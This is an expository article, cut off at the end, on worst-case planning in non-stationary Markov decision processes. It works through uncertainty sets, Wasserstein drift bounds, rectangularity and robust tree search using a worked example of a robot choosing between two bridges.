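# Robust planning in non-stationary Markov decision processes: bounding how transitions and rewards may drift

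## Planning with a model that goes out of date

Robust planning in non-stationary Markov decision processes is the study of how an agent should act when its environment keeps changing and it has a good model only of the present. It is part of reinforcement learning and operations research, and much of its mathematics comes from game theory. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) gives two motivating examples: a glider planning its path through a changing atmosphere, and a vehicle crossing a city whose congestion shifts during the trip. A pilot can use instruments to measure current air conditions fairly well, but not to learn what they will be in twenty minutes. One remedy is to assume a limit on how fast the environment can change, and to choose the plan that does best under the worst change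 within that limit.

### A robot between two bridges

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

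A robot stands on an island between two bridges, in a simplified version of the grid on which Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested their planner. The right bridge has two planks and no railings, and the robot can cross it to a goal in three moves. The left bridge has railings, but the robot needs five moves to reach the goal on that side. The reward is +1 for reaching either goal, −1 for falling into the water, and 0 for every other move. Reaching a goal or falling ends the run. For now, the planks are dry and the robot never slips.

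A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts moves from zero and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand goal arrives on the third move and is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The left-hand goal arrives on the fifth and is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

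$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Working backwards from the right-hand goal gives values of 1 for the second plank, 0.9 for the first plank and 0.81 for the island, so the robot should go right.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts policies by whether they may depend on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone, in which case they are called stationary. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, he proves that a single stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. The planner can therefore look for one fixed action per state. The proof applies the same Bellman equation at every step, which is valid only if $P$ and $r$ do not change.

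### When the probabilities depend on the date

Now let the right bridge ice over. The chance that a move there ends in the water is 0 on the first move, 0.1 on the second, 0.2 on the third, and so on. This is a non-stationary MDP, one whose transition probabilities $p_t$ or rewards $r_t$ depend on the time step $t$. A policy becomes a sequence of decision rules, one for each step, and values carry a date as well:

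$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_t(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Here $V_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and then following $\pi$. The robot that walks right gets across with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which contributes 0.583 to the expected return after discounting. Possible falls on the second and third moves subtract 0.09 and 0.146, leaving 0.347, far below the left bridge's 0.656.

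The best action in a given state can also change over time. When the robot is on the first plank at step 0, walking on is worth 0.72 and turning back to take the left bridge is worth 0.59. On the same plank at step 1, walking on is worth 0.386 and turning back is worth 0.431, so no stationary policy chooses the best action at both steps.

An obvious repair is to make time part of the state. "First plank at step 0" and "first plank at step 1" become two different states, and the enlarged process is an ordinary MDP again. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Pardo and colleagues with using this approach in 2018 for tasks of fixed length, where it improved existing learning algorithms. In Chen and Allen's own tests, on a grid whose dynamics change with time, time-indexed methods found the best routes,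 but ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience, did not.

The repair works as notation, but it helps a learning agent only if the agent can go back to the start. If the bridge ices over in the same way every morning, the robot can try each plank at each hour and fill in the table over many mornings. If there is only one run, the robot passes through each moment once. It cannot sample step 10 while it is at step 2, and any data it collects at step 10 come too late to guide its decision there. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson put it, "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis". The glider is in this position because today's weather will not recur.

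The agent can plausibly have a snapshot model, which is the ordinary MDP obtained by freezing the non-stationary one at the present step. A snapshot planner solves that MDP as if it would last forever, takes one action, then obtains a new snapshot and repeats the process. At step 0 the robot's snapshot contains no ice, so the planner computes a value of 0.81 for the right bridge and sends the robot that way, although the true value is 0.347.

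The planner chooses wrongly at both steps, even though it has a new, accurate snapshot each time. At step 1 the robot stands on the first plank, and in the snapshot every move on the bridge slips with probability 0.1. The planner treats that probability as fixed, so it values walking on at 0.548 and turning back at 0.431, and the robot walks on. Walking on is actually worth 0.386, because the following move will slip with probability 0.2.

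### How far has a distribution moved?

Any limit on change needs a way to measure it, and for transition probabilities that means a distance between probability distributions. Two distances do most of the work, and Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, set out both. The total variation distance between distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. On a finite set this comes to

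$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |\mu(x)-\nu(x)|,$$

which is the share of probability mass that one must move to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ also takes account of how far the mass travels:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \inf_J \; \mathbb{E}_J\,[d(X,Y)],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and $J$ ranges over all the ways of pairing a draw $X$ from $\mu$ with a draw $Y$ from $\nu$. Each pairing is a plan for carting the mass from one distribution to the other, and $W_1$ is the average haul under the cheapest plan.

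When the robot steps off the first plank of a dry bridge, it lands on the second plank for certain. On the icy bridge at step 2, it lands there with probability 0.8 and falls into the water on each side of the first plank with probability 0.1. Each of these water cells is two cells from the second plank, one back and one across. The total variation distance between the dry and icy outcome distributions is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 cells. If a slip instead sent the robot twenty cells from the second plank, the total variation distance would still be 0.2, but $W_1$ would be 4 cells.

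Gibbs and Su prove that on a finite map, $W_1$ is at least the total variation distance times the smallest gap between two states, and at most the total variation distance times the largest gap. On a big map these bounds are far apart. In continuous space, two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point, with the points a millimetre apart, have the maximum total variation distance of 1 but a $W_1$ of only one millimetre. Conversely, if a distribution puts probability $1/n$ on a point at distance $n$ from the origin and the rest on the origin, its total variation distance from a distribution entirely on the origin shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, while $W_1$ stays at 1.

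The choice of distance depends on what the planner wants to bound. A bound on $W_1$ limits the change in the expectation of any function that varies by at most 1 per unit of distance. It suits problems where nearby states are worth about the same, as for a glider that ends up ten metres off course. A bound on total variation limits the change in the expectation of any bounded function. It suits problems where the states are only labels ("working", "broken") or where only one event, such as a fall, matters. Lecarpentier and Rachelson choose $W_1$ because it respects the geometry of the state space. They reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory, because it is infinite for distributions that share no outcomes. It can also be infinite for distributions that share some. In the bridge example, the divergence of the icy distribution from the dry one is infinite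 with even a trace of ice, because the dry model gives the water probability zero.

The bridge is a slightly awkward case for $W_1$, though, because a small $W_1$ guarantees a small loss only where values change gently from cell to cell. The second plank and the water beside it are one cell apart, but for a robot stepping off the first plank, landing on the second is worth 0.9 and landing in the water is worth −1, a difference of 1.9. Moving a tenth of the probability from the plank to the water is a $W_1$ change of 0.1, but it lowers the expected return by 0.19.

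With a distance in hand, Lipschitz continuity supplies the speed limit. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ is never more than $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. Here the input is time and the output is a transition distribution, so the condition reads

$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p_{t'}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le L\,|t-t'|.$$

The ice shifts a tenth of the probability by two cells at each step, so it meets the condition with $L = 0.2$. In discrete time and on a finite map, every change meets the condition for some $L$. Even a bridge that collapses overnight meets it with $L = 2$ if all the probability moves two cells. How much the assumption rules out therefore depends only on the size of $L$, which someone has to justify. A drift bound sets one such limit for transitions and another for rewards.

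### Looking ahead with a tree

Planners that compute one action at a time often do it by tree search. The root of the tree is the present state. Decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the environment picks the next state, and values pass back from the leaves to the root. A full tree grows fast: with ten states and four actions, looking five moves ahead can take 40⁵ leaves, about 100 million. Monte Carlo tree search grows only the promising parts. Each round follows the existing tree down to a leaf, adds a new node, plays out the rest of the run with some simple default policy, and updates the averages along the path. The usual rule for the descent is UCT, due to Kocsis and Szepesvári. As *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives it, UCT picks the action with the highest

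$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return so far, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits, and $C$ is a constant, typically $\sqrt2$. After 100 visits to a state, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus of about 0.96 and one with 90 tries gets 0.32, so the search keeps returning to neglected options.

All the simulated runs come from the agent's model. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* that the method often relies on the simulator and the real dynamics being identical, which is true in chess and Go but rarely outside such games. Extra computing time does not help the robot when its simulator is a snapshot, because a million more runs would only bring its estimate for the right bridge closer to 0.81.

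### Four questions that separate the settings

Researchers have studied many versions of this problem, and results for one seldom carry over to another. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit for simulating non-stationary MDPs and classifies eleven earlier works in a table. Four of the table's columns matter most for planning: what changes, whether the agent is notified of a change, whether it knows the new model, and whether the change is bounded. A fifth column describes the pattern of the change.

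Six of the eleven papers, including Lecarpentier and Rachelson's, show the range of settings studied. Garivier and Moulines (2011) study bandits (decision problems with a single state) whose rewards jump at unknown times. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) let everything change at every step. Ornik and Topcu (2021) estimate a moving transition function from data. Pettet et al. (2024) and Luo et al. (2024) study a single sudden change.

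| Work | What changes | Notice of change? | New model known? | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garivier and Moulines | Rewards | No | No | No |
| Cheung and colleagues | Transitions, rewards | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Ornik and Topcu | Transitions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Transitions | Yes | No | No |
| Pettet and colleagues | Transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lecarpentier and Rachelson | Transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

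"Transitions" in the last row is too narrow, because Lecarpentier and Rachelson bound the drift of rewards as well as of transitions. "Known" in that row refers only to the current parameters, and future ones are unknown.

A robot might be told that the bridge has become more slippery but not by how much. It might know the new slip probability but have no time to train a new policy. Or it might be told nothing and keep using the old probability. The toolkit lets an experimenter choose whether the agent receives only a flag that something has changed or also the size of the change. The agent can also request a frozen copy of the environment to plan in. This copy is up to date if detailed notification is switched on; otherwise it is a copy of the original environment.

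The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) instead classifies problems by which part changes, what pattern the change follows over time, and what the agent can observe of it. It does not classify them by the size of the change. That may be reasonable for agents that adapt after a change has happened, but a worst-case planner needs a limit on the size. If the environment may become anything by the next step, then in the worst case the robot's first move ends in the water whichever way it goes. Both bridges are then worth −1, and the planner has no reason to prefer either.

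## Robust planning with an uncertainty set that does not change

The simplest way to limit a changing environment is to fix, once and for all, the models it may follow. This collection is the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, and a robust MDP is the problem of finding the policy with the highest worst-case value over it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

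The minimum can be pictured as the choice of an adversary who knows the policy and picks the model under which it performs worst. Satia and Lave (1973) studied this max-min problem in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* and adapted policy iteration to it. The modern theory goes back to *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers are motivated by estimation error, because optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities that the planner knows only roughly. If the data yield a set that contains the true, fixed model with probability 95%, the robust policy earns at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. Grand-Clément leaves the proof of this result as an exercise.

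### One backup on the icy bridge

Suppose the robot on the island knows only that any move onto, along or off the right bridge ends in the water with a probability between 0 and 0.2. The left bridge, with its railings, is safe. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible outcome distributions for action $a$ in state $s$.

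On the second plank, the last move is worth $(1-q)\cdot 1-q$ if the slip probability is $q$. The adversary chooses $q=0.2$, which gives 0.6. On the first plank, the worst-case value of walking on is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.232, and the worst-case value of turning back towards the left bridge is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.2 = 0.272. The robust action on the first plank is therefore to turn back, with a value of 0.272. One more backup gives about −0.004 for stepping onto the right bridge from the island, compared with 0.656 for going left.

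On a larger map the planner starts from arbitrary values and repeats the backup everywhere. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. Unlike an ordinary backup, each robust backup also requires solving the inner minimum, which is easy for many common sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used sets bounded by Kullback–Leibler divergence and found an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

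### Why the worst case splits up

The backup on the first plank used the worst slip probability there, regardless of the adversary's choice on the second. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Formally, $\mathcal P$ is the Cartesian product of the sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, so any combination of permitted outcome distributions is a permitted model. Iyengar proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust problem under a rectangularity condition.

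The reason is that rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom as an ordinary planner, who can maximise state by state because a stationary policy lets the planner choose the action in each state independently. Once the robot has fixed its policy, the adversary faces an MDP of their own, whose "actions" are the distributions in $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ and whose rewards are the robot's losses.

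Coupled constraints break the symmetry. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the three moves across the right bridge is slippery, with a slip probability of at most 0.05. In the worst case the first move is slippery, and going right is still worth 0.95 × 0.81 − 0.05 ≈ 0.72, which is better than the left bridge. A rectangular set cannot include the "at most one" limit, so it allows all three moves to slip with probability 0.05. The value of going right then drops to 0.565, and the robot goes left. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, argue more generally that uncoupled uncertainty can give highly conservative solutions. They instead use a model in which a shared matrix of uncertain factors determines the transitions from different states.

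Without the condition, even computing the worst-case value of one given policy can be NP-hard for a general convex set, which means that probably no algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The proof that Grand-Clément presents reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem to this computation. The states are the nodes of a graph, and the agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever it visits the starting node. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the edges, provided that the probabilities flowing into each node also add up to 1, which couples the states. To keep the reward low, the adversary tries to delay the agent's return to the start, and at best it can send the agent through all $n$ nodes before each return. The worst-case value equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when such a tour, called a Hamiltonian cycle, exists.

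Rectangularity is also close to the weakest condition that works. Grand-Clément's notes, dated November 2026, prove that if the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer on a closed set for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then the set is rectangular once one adds all mixtures of its members. Requiring this for every reward function matters because some coupled sets keep good properties when rewards depend only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

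A milder version of the condition, called s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but constrains its choices jointly across the actions in that state. The planner can still solve the problem state by state, but the best policy may have to randomise, whereas full rectangularity always allows a deterministic one.

### An adversary who chooses once and one who keeps choosing

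In the formula at the start of this section, the adversary picks one model, which stays fixed for the whole run. Modeling a changing environment requires an adversary who picks again at every step. The difference between the two can be large, as a simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows.

A machine has two levers, one that pays 1 and one that pays nothing. Each round takes two steps, with the payment on the second, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary must decide before the first round which lever pays, the agent can pull one at random, see whether it pays, and pull the paying lever from then on, for an expected value of 4.29. If the adversary can decide again each round, before seeing the agent's choice, past payments don't help the agent predict the next one, so it can do no better than pick at random every time, for an expected value of 2.37. If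 the adversary can decide after seeing which lever the agent has pulled, the value is 0.

With the two levers, learning can help against an adversary who chooses the model once, but not against one who chooses again at every step. Under full rectangularity, learning can't help against either. The levers are two actions in the same state, so a rectangular set that lets each one fail also contains a single, permanent model in which both fail, and the one-off value is also 0. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for closed rectangular sets, the one-off and per-step adversaries give the same value, whether or not the per-step adversary sees the current state and action. One stationary policy is optimal against both. Against a stationary policy, the adversary's own problem is an MDP, which always has a stationary solution, so the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the model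 later.

For s-rectangular sets, the value is the same under the one-off and per-step adversaries if the set is convex and the per-step adversary does not see the action. The lever set is not convex because it contains only two models. Adding all mixtures of the two models lets a one-off adversary make each lever give a reward half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and the value falls to 2.37.

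Without rectangularity of either kind, there can be a gap even when the agent has no choices. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model sends it to the first state from anywhere, the other sends it to the second, and mixtures of the two are allowed. A per-step adversary alternates between the models, so the agent never stays put and earns 0. A one-off adversary's best choice is a nearly even mixture, which still gives the agent about 4.99 when $\gamma=0.9$. A rectangular set built from the same parts would include a fixed model that always swaps the two states, so a one-off adversary could also hold the agent to 0.

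### Change at any speed, and what it costs

It follows that a planner who solves a rectangular robust MDP gets protection against change without asking for it. Let $\pi$ be the robust policy and $v$ its robust value. By the Bellman equation, every model $P$ in the set satisfies

$$v(s)\;\le\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Applying this at each step $t$, with whatever model $P_t$ holds then, shows that $v(s_0)$ is at most the expected reward collected over the first $T$ steps plus $\gamma^T$ times the expected value of the state reached. That last term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The argument does not depend on how $P_t$ differs from $P_{t+1}$, so the guarantee is the same whether the ice spreads over an hour or comes and goes between one move and the next.

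This caution lowers the robot's reward if the bridge stays dry, because going left earns 0.656 and going right would have earned 0.81. The robot avoids the right bridge once the uncertainty set allows a slip probability of about 0.03 per move, well below 0.2.

A fixed set also has to be wide enough for the whole run. The smallest fixed range that covers the earlier icing schedule is 0 to 0.2, so the planner allows for the third move's ice even on the first move. Under that range, walking straight across has a worst-case value of −0.033, although its true value under the schedule is 0.347. Over ten moves of the same drift, the range would have to reach 0.9. A set that starts at the snapshot and widens with time would be less pessimistic.

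Where the planner places the uncertainty matters as much as its size. If a cautious designer allows a 0.2 chance of falling on every move, with or without railings, the left bridge now has five dangerous moves and a worst-case value of −0.361, while the right bridge has three dangerous moves and a worst-case value of −0.033. The robot takes the icy right bridge because it is shorter.

### Early models of an environment that varies within bounds

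Three earlier lines of work also keep the environment inside a fixed neighbourhood, but with different aims. *Bounded-parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000) gives each transition probability and each reward a lower and an upper limit. For a given policy, its algorithm computes the tightest interval for each state that contains the policy's value in every ordinary MDP within the limits. To find the lower end, the algorithm ranks the possible next states by value and moves as much probability as the limits allow towards the worst. A second algorithm finds policies that are optimal for the lower (pessimistic) or upper (optimistic) end. Both algorithms converge in a polynomial number of iterations for a fixed discount factor. Since the limits apply separately to each state and action, the pessimistic version is a rectangular robust MDP, and its plan has the tolerance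 of change described above.

Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs: Learning in Varying Environments*, let the transition probabilities vary over time as long as they stay within $\varepsilon$ of a base model. They prove that ordinary Q-learning still finds a near-optimal policy, with an eventual error in its values proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their objective does not include an adversary.

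Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, extend this to costs. In their $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-MDPs, transitions must stay within $\varepsilon$ of a base model and costs within $\delta$, but only in the limit, so large early disturbances do no lasting harm. They prove that the values learned by methods such as Q-learning eventually come within a bounded distance of the base model's optimal values. They also show that optimal values depend Lipschitz-continuously on costs and transition probabilities, though not on the discount factor.

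Unlike a robust guarantee, these last two results give no lower bound on the return while the agent is still learning, so they are of little use to a robot that crosses once. Their advantage is that the agent does not need to know the base model, or how far the environment differs from it, before it starts.

### Robust planning from samples, one decision at a time

Sweeping over every state is infeasible on a large map, and an agent that replans at each step needs an answer only for its current state. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, adapt an older tree-search method, Sparse Sampling, to robust planning from the current state. Sparse Sampling tries each action in the current state, draws $C$ next states from a simulator, repeats this from each of those states down to depth $H$, and averages the results on the way back up. Robust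 Sparse Sampling replaces the average with a worst case over all distributions within total variation distance $\rho$ of the simulator's.

That worst case looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a problem in one variable. Let $\hat V(s'_i)$ be the estimated value of the $i$-th sampled state, and write $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. The robust value of an action is then

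$$\hat Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{\eta}\Big[(1-\rho)\,\eta-\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big(\eta-\hat V(s'_i)\big)_+\Big].$$

The formula assumes non-negative rewards and a "fail state" of value 0 that the agent never leaves. The bracket represents an adversary sending the best $\rho$ share of the outcomes to the fail state. If five samples have values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.6. With $\rho=0.2$, the top sample counts as zero and the robust average is 0.4. Finding the best $\eta$ takes little more than sorting the samples.

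Shazman and colleagues prove that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable choices of $C$ and $H$ bring the worst-case value of the resulting policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Neither $C$ nor $H$ depends on the number of states, so the method also covers continuous state spaces. But with four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$ (3% of the largest possible return), the theorem requires a depth of 22 and about 390 million samples per action at every node, which gives a tree of around $10^{202}$ nodes.

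The experiments use far smaller trees, so their results are evidence for the method but not for the theorem. One task is an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and otherwise slides sideways. Next to the holes, the simulator overstates that probability by $\rho$. With a depth of 3 and 50 samples per action, the two planners compare as follows over 1,000 runs:

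| Model error $\rho$ | Robust Sparse Sampling | Sparse Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The figures are average discounted returns, with standard errors of about 0.01, so the first row is a tie. Ordinary Sparse Sampling with the true model earned 0.249. The second task was to balance a pole on a cart that crosses a narrow zone of unmodelled noise. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the noise was low, but better once the noise was large enough.

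In both tasks, the planner used the robust backup only in states where the simulator was wrong, and the plain average everywhere else. This avoids needless caution where the simulator is accurate, but it requires knowing where the simulator is wrong. In the lake task, the planner was also given the exact size of the error. Shazman and colleagues count the need to know $\rho$ in advance among the method's main limitations, and expect $\rho$ to be hardest to estimate where the dynamics change over time.

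## Lipschitz drift bounds and the set of futures they allow

A drift bound lets the uncertainty set start at the snapshot and widen with time. Lecarpentier and Rachelson set the rate of widening with two constants, $L_p$ for transitions and $L_r$ for rewards. Their definition applies the earlier Lipschitz condition to every state $s$ and action $a$, and adds a matching limit on the reward for every next state $s'$:

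$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'| \quad\text{and}\quad |r_t(s,a,s')-r_{t'}(s,a,s')|\le L_r\,|t-t'|.$$

For the icing bridge, $L_p=0.2$ cells per step and $L_r=0$.

The constant $L_p$ limits how much the adversary can shift the transition probabilities, but not which cells it shifts them toward. One step ahead, ice puts a 0.1 chance on water cells two cells from the second plank. The water beside the second plank is one cell away, so the same bound lets the adversary put a 0.2 chance there. A bound just large enough to allow the ice therefore also allows worse changes.

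A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper suggested that total variation might suit discrete maps better than the Wasserstein distance. Lecarpentier and Rachelson replied that total variation would produce worst cases with little physical meaning, such as a right turn from a street in Montreal that ends in a street in Vancouver. The Wasserstein bound allows such a jump only with very low probability. If $L_p$ is 100 metres per step, the adversary can give an outcome 4,000 kilometres away a probability of at most 1 in 40,000 one step ahead.

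Drift is counted per step for convenience, but the bound should apply to clock time, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson note. If icing on a bridge can cause drift of up to 0.02 per second, the planner should allow for up to 0.06 over a three-second move. Known durations cause no difficulty, but Lecarpentier and Rachelson expected random ones to be harder to handle.

### Limits between neighbours and limits from the snapshot

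Let $p_0$ be the snapshot and $p_k$ the transition model $k$ steps later, for some fixed state and action. The step-by-step set contains every sequence of models in which each model is within the drift bound of the one before it:

$$W_1(p_{k+1},p_k)\le L_p\quad\text{for } k=0,1,2,\dots,$$

with the matching limit on rewards. These are exactly the futures that satisfy the Lipschitz definition, because a change over several steps cannot exceed the sum of the single-step changes.

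The relaxed set drops the limit between neighbours and keeps only a limit on the distance from the snapshot:

$$W_1(p_k,p_0)\le k\,L_p .$$

The models allowed at depth $k$ form a ball around the snapshot. Its radius is zero for the present move and grows by $L_p$ with each step, so the balls together look like a cone with the snapshot at its tip.

Both sets improve on a fixed one because they stay narrow in the near future. Suppose that the chance of a fall is 0 now and can rise by 0.02 a step. Over the next ten steps, the adversary can raise it to at most 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.20, so the worst-case chance of surviving all ten is 0.98 × 0.96 × … × 0.80 ≈ 0.31. A fixed set needs a radius of 0.2 from the start to cover the same steps, and its worst case is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Over twenty steps, the worst-case chance of survival is 0.007 with the growing set and 0.00004 with a fixed set, which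 now needs a radius of 0.4.

Suppose the planner on the bridge knows that only the right-hand moves can become slippery and that their slip probability rises by at most 0.1 per step. Walking straight across then has a worst-case value of 0.347. This is also its true value under the icing schedule, because that schedule is the worst case the limit allows. The smallest fixed range that covered the schedule gave a worst-case value of −0.033.

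### Why only the relaxed set is easy to plan with

A robust Bellman backup works from the last step towards the first. To value the fourth step ahead, the planner has to know which models the adversary may choose there. Under the step-by-step limit, that depends on the model at the third step, which the backward pass has not yet reached. The adversary may also do less harm at one step so that it can do more at the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson attribute the difficulty to this dependence between snapshots and to the combinatorial number of options the adversary has.

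Adding the current model to the state would make backups possible again, because the adversary's next options would then depend only on the enlarged state. But even with ten states and four actions, a model consists of 40 distributions with nine free probabilities each, or 360 numbers. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, use this approach for environments described by a few physical parameters.

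In the relaxed set, the snapshot and the depth $k$ determine each ball in advance, whatever the adversary does at other steps. Once time is part of the state, the relaxed set is therefore rectangular, and the robust backup applies:

$$\hat V_k(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p,\,R}\Big[R+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat V_{k+1}(s')\Big].$$

Here $p$ ranges over the ball of radius $kL_p$ around the snapshot's distribution for $s$ and $a$, and $R$ ranges over all numbers within $kL_R$ of the snapshot's expected reward. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), computes these backups on a search tree. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-reviewer called the approach "a rather straightforward application" of existing robust-MDP techniques. That is a fair description of the solution method, since the new element is the shape of the set.

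Expected reward, whose drift rate is $L_R$, can change even when every individual reward stays the same, because the outcomes become more or less likely. Lecarpentier and Rachelson set $L_R=L_r+L_p$. When a reviewer considered this a strong extra assumption, they replied that it always follows from the definition, but their proof works only if the rewards for two next states differ by no more than the distance between those states. Keeping rewards between −1 and 1 does not guarantee this. On a grid where a goal worth +1 and a hole worth −1 are neighbours, $L_r+2L_p$ is a safe rate.

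The backup also adds some pessimism by letting the adversary choose $R$ and $p$ independently. Part of $L_R$ is included only because transitions can change, but the adversary can use that part to lower the reward while changing the transitions in a different harmful way.

### The relaxed set leaves nothing out

Lecarpentier and Rachelson acknowledge that the relaxation can violate the step-by-step limit. This might suggest that the planner could overlook a dangerous future, but the triangle inequality rules that out. Take any sequence in the step-by-step set and fix a state and an action. Then

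$$W_1(p_k,p_0)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}W_1(p_i,p_{i-1})\;\le\;k\,L_p,$$

and the same argument works for rewards. Every sequence in the step-by-step set is therefore also in the relaxed set. An adversary with more options can do at least as much harm, so for any policy

$$\text{relaxed worst-case value}\;\le\;\text{step-by-step worst-case value}\;\le\;\text{true value},$$

as long as $L_p$ and $L_r$ are large enough to cover the real drift. The relaxed value is a guarantee that the planner can rely on. What the relaxation can do is make the planner guard against impossible futures and reject good plans because of them.

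The guarantee also holds after replanning. After one move the agent obtains a new snapshot $p_1$ and draws a new cone from it. By the same inequality, any model within $(k-1)L_p$ of $p_1$ is within $kL_p$ of $p_0$. The new cone therefore lies inside the old one, and the worst-case value of continuing with the old plan cannot fall. For example, when the robot has stepped onto the first plank at step 1, the old cone allows slip probabilities of up to 0.1 on the next move and 0.2 on the one after, so walking on is worth 0.386 in the worst case. If the new snapshot is still dry, these limits fall to 0 and 0.1, and the worst-case value rises to 0.72.

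At any single depth, the relaxed set is no larger than it has to be. Let $q$ be any distribution within $kL_p$ of the snapshot. The environment can reach $q$ in $k$ equal steps along the straight line

$$p_i=p_0+\tfrac{i}{k}\,(q-p_0),\qquad i=0,1,\dots,k.$$

Along such a line, $W_1$ grows in proportion to the fraction covered, so each step moves the model by at most $L_p$. Every model in the ball can therefore occur at that depth, and only some combinations of models across depths are impossible. In Grand-Clément's terms, the relaxed set is the rectangular extension of the step-by-step set, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

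For this reason, an ordinary backup over states and time steps cannot recover the step-by-step value. The backup at depth $k$ considers only the models allowed at depth $k$, and these are the same in both sets, so it returns the relaxed value for either set. The step-by-step problem may still be tractable for drift-limited sets, because the NP-hardness result for general sets does not show that these are among the hard ones. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also note that planners can use approximations or algorithms for specially structured sets.

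### Futures that cannot happen

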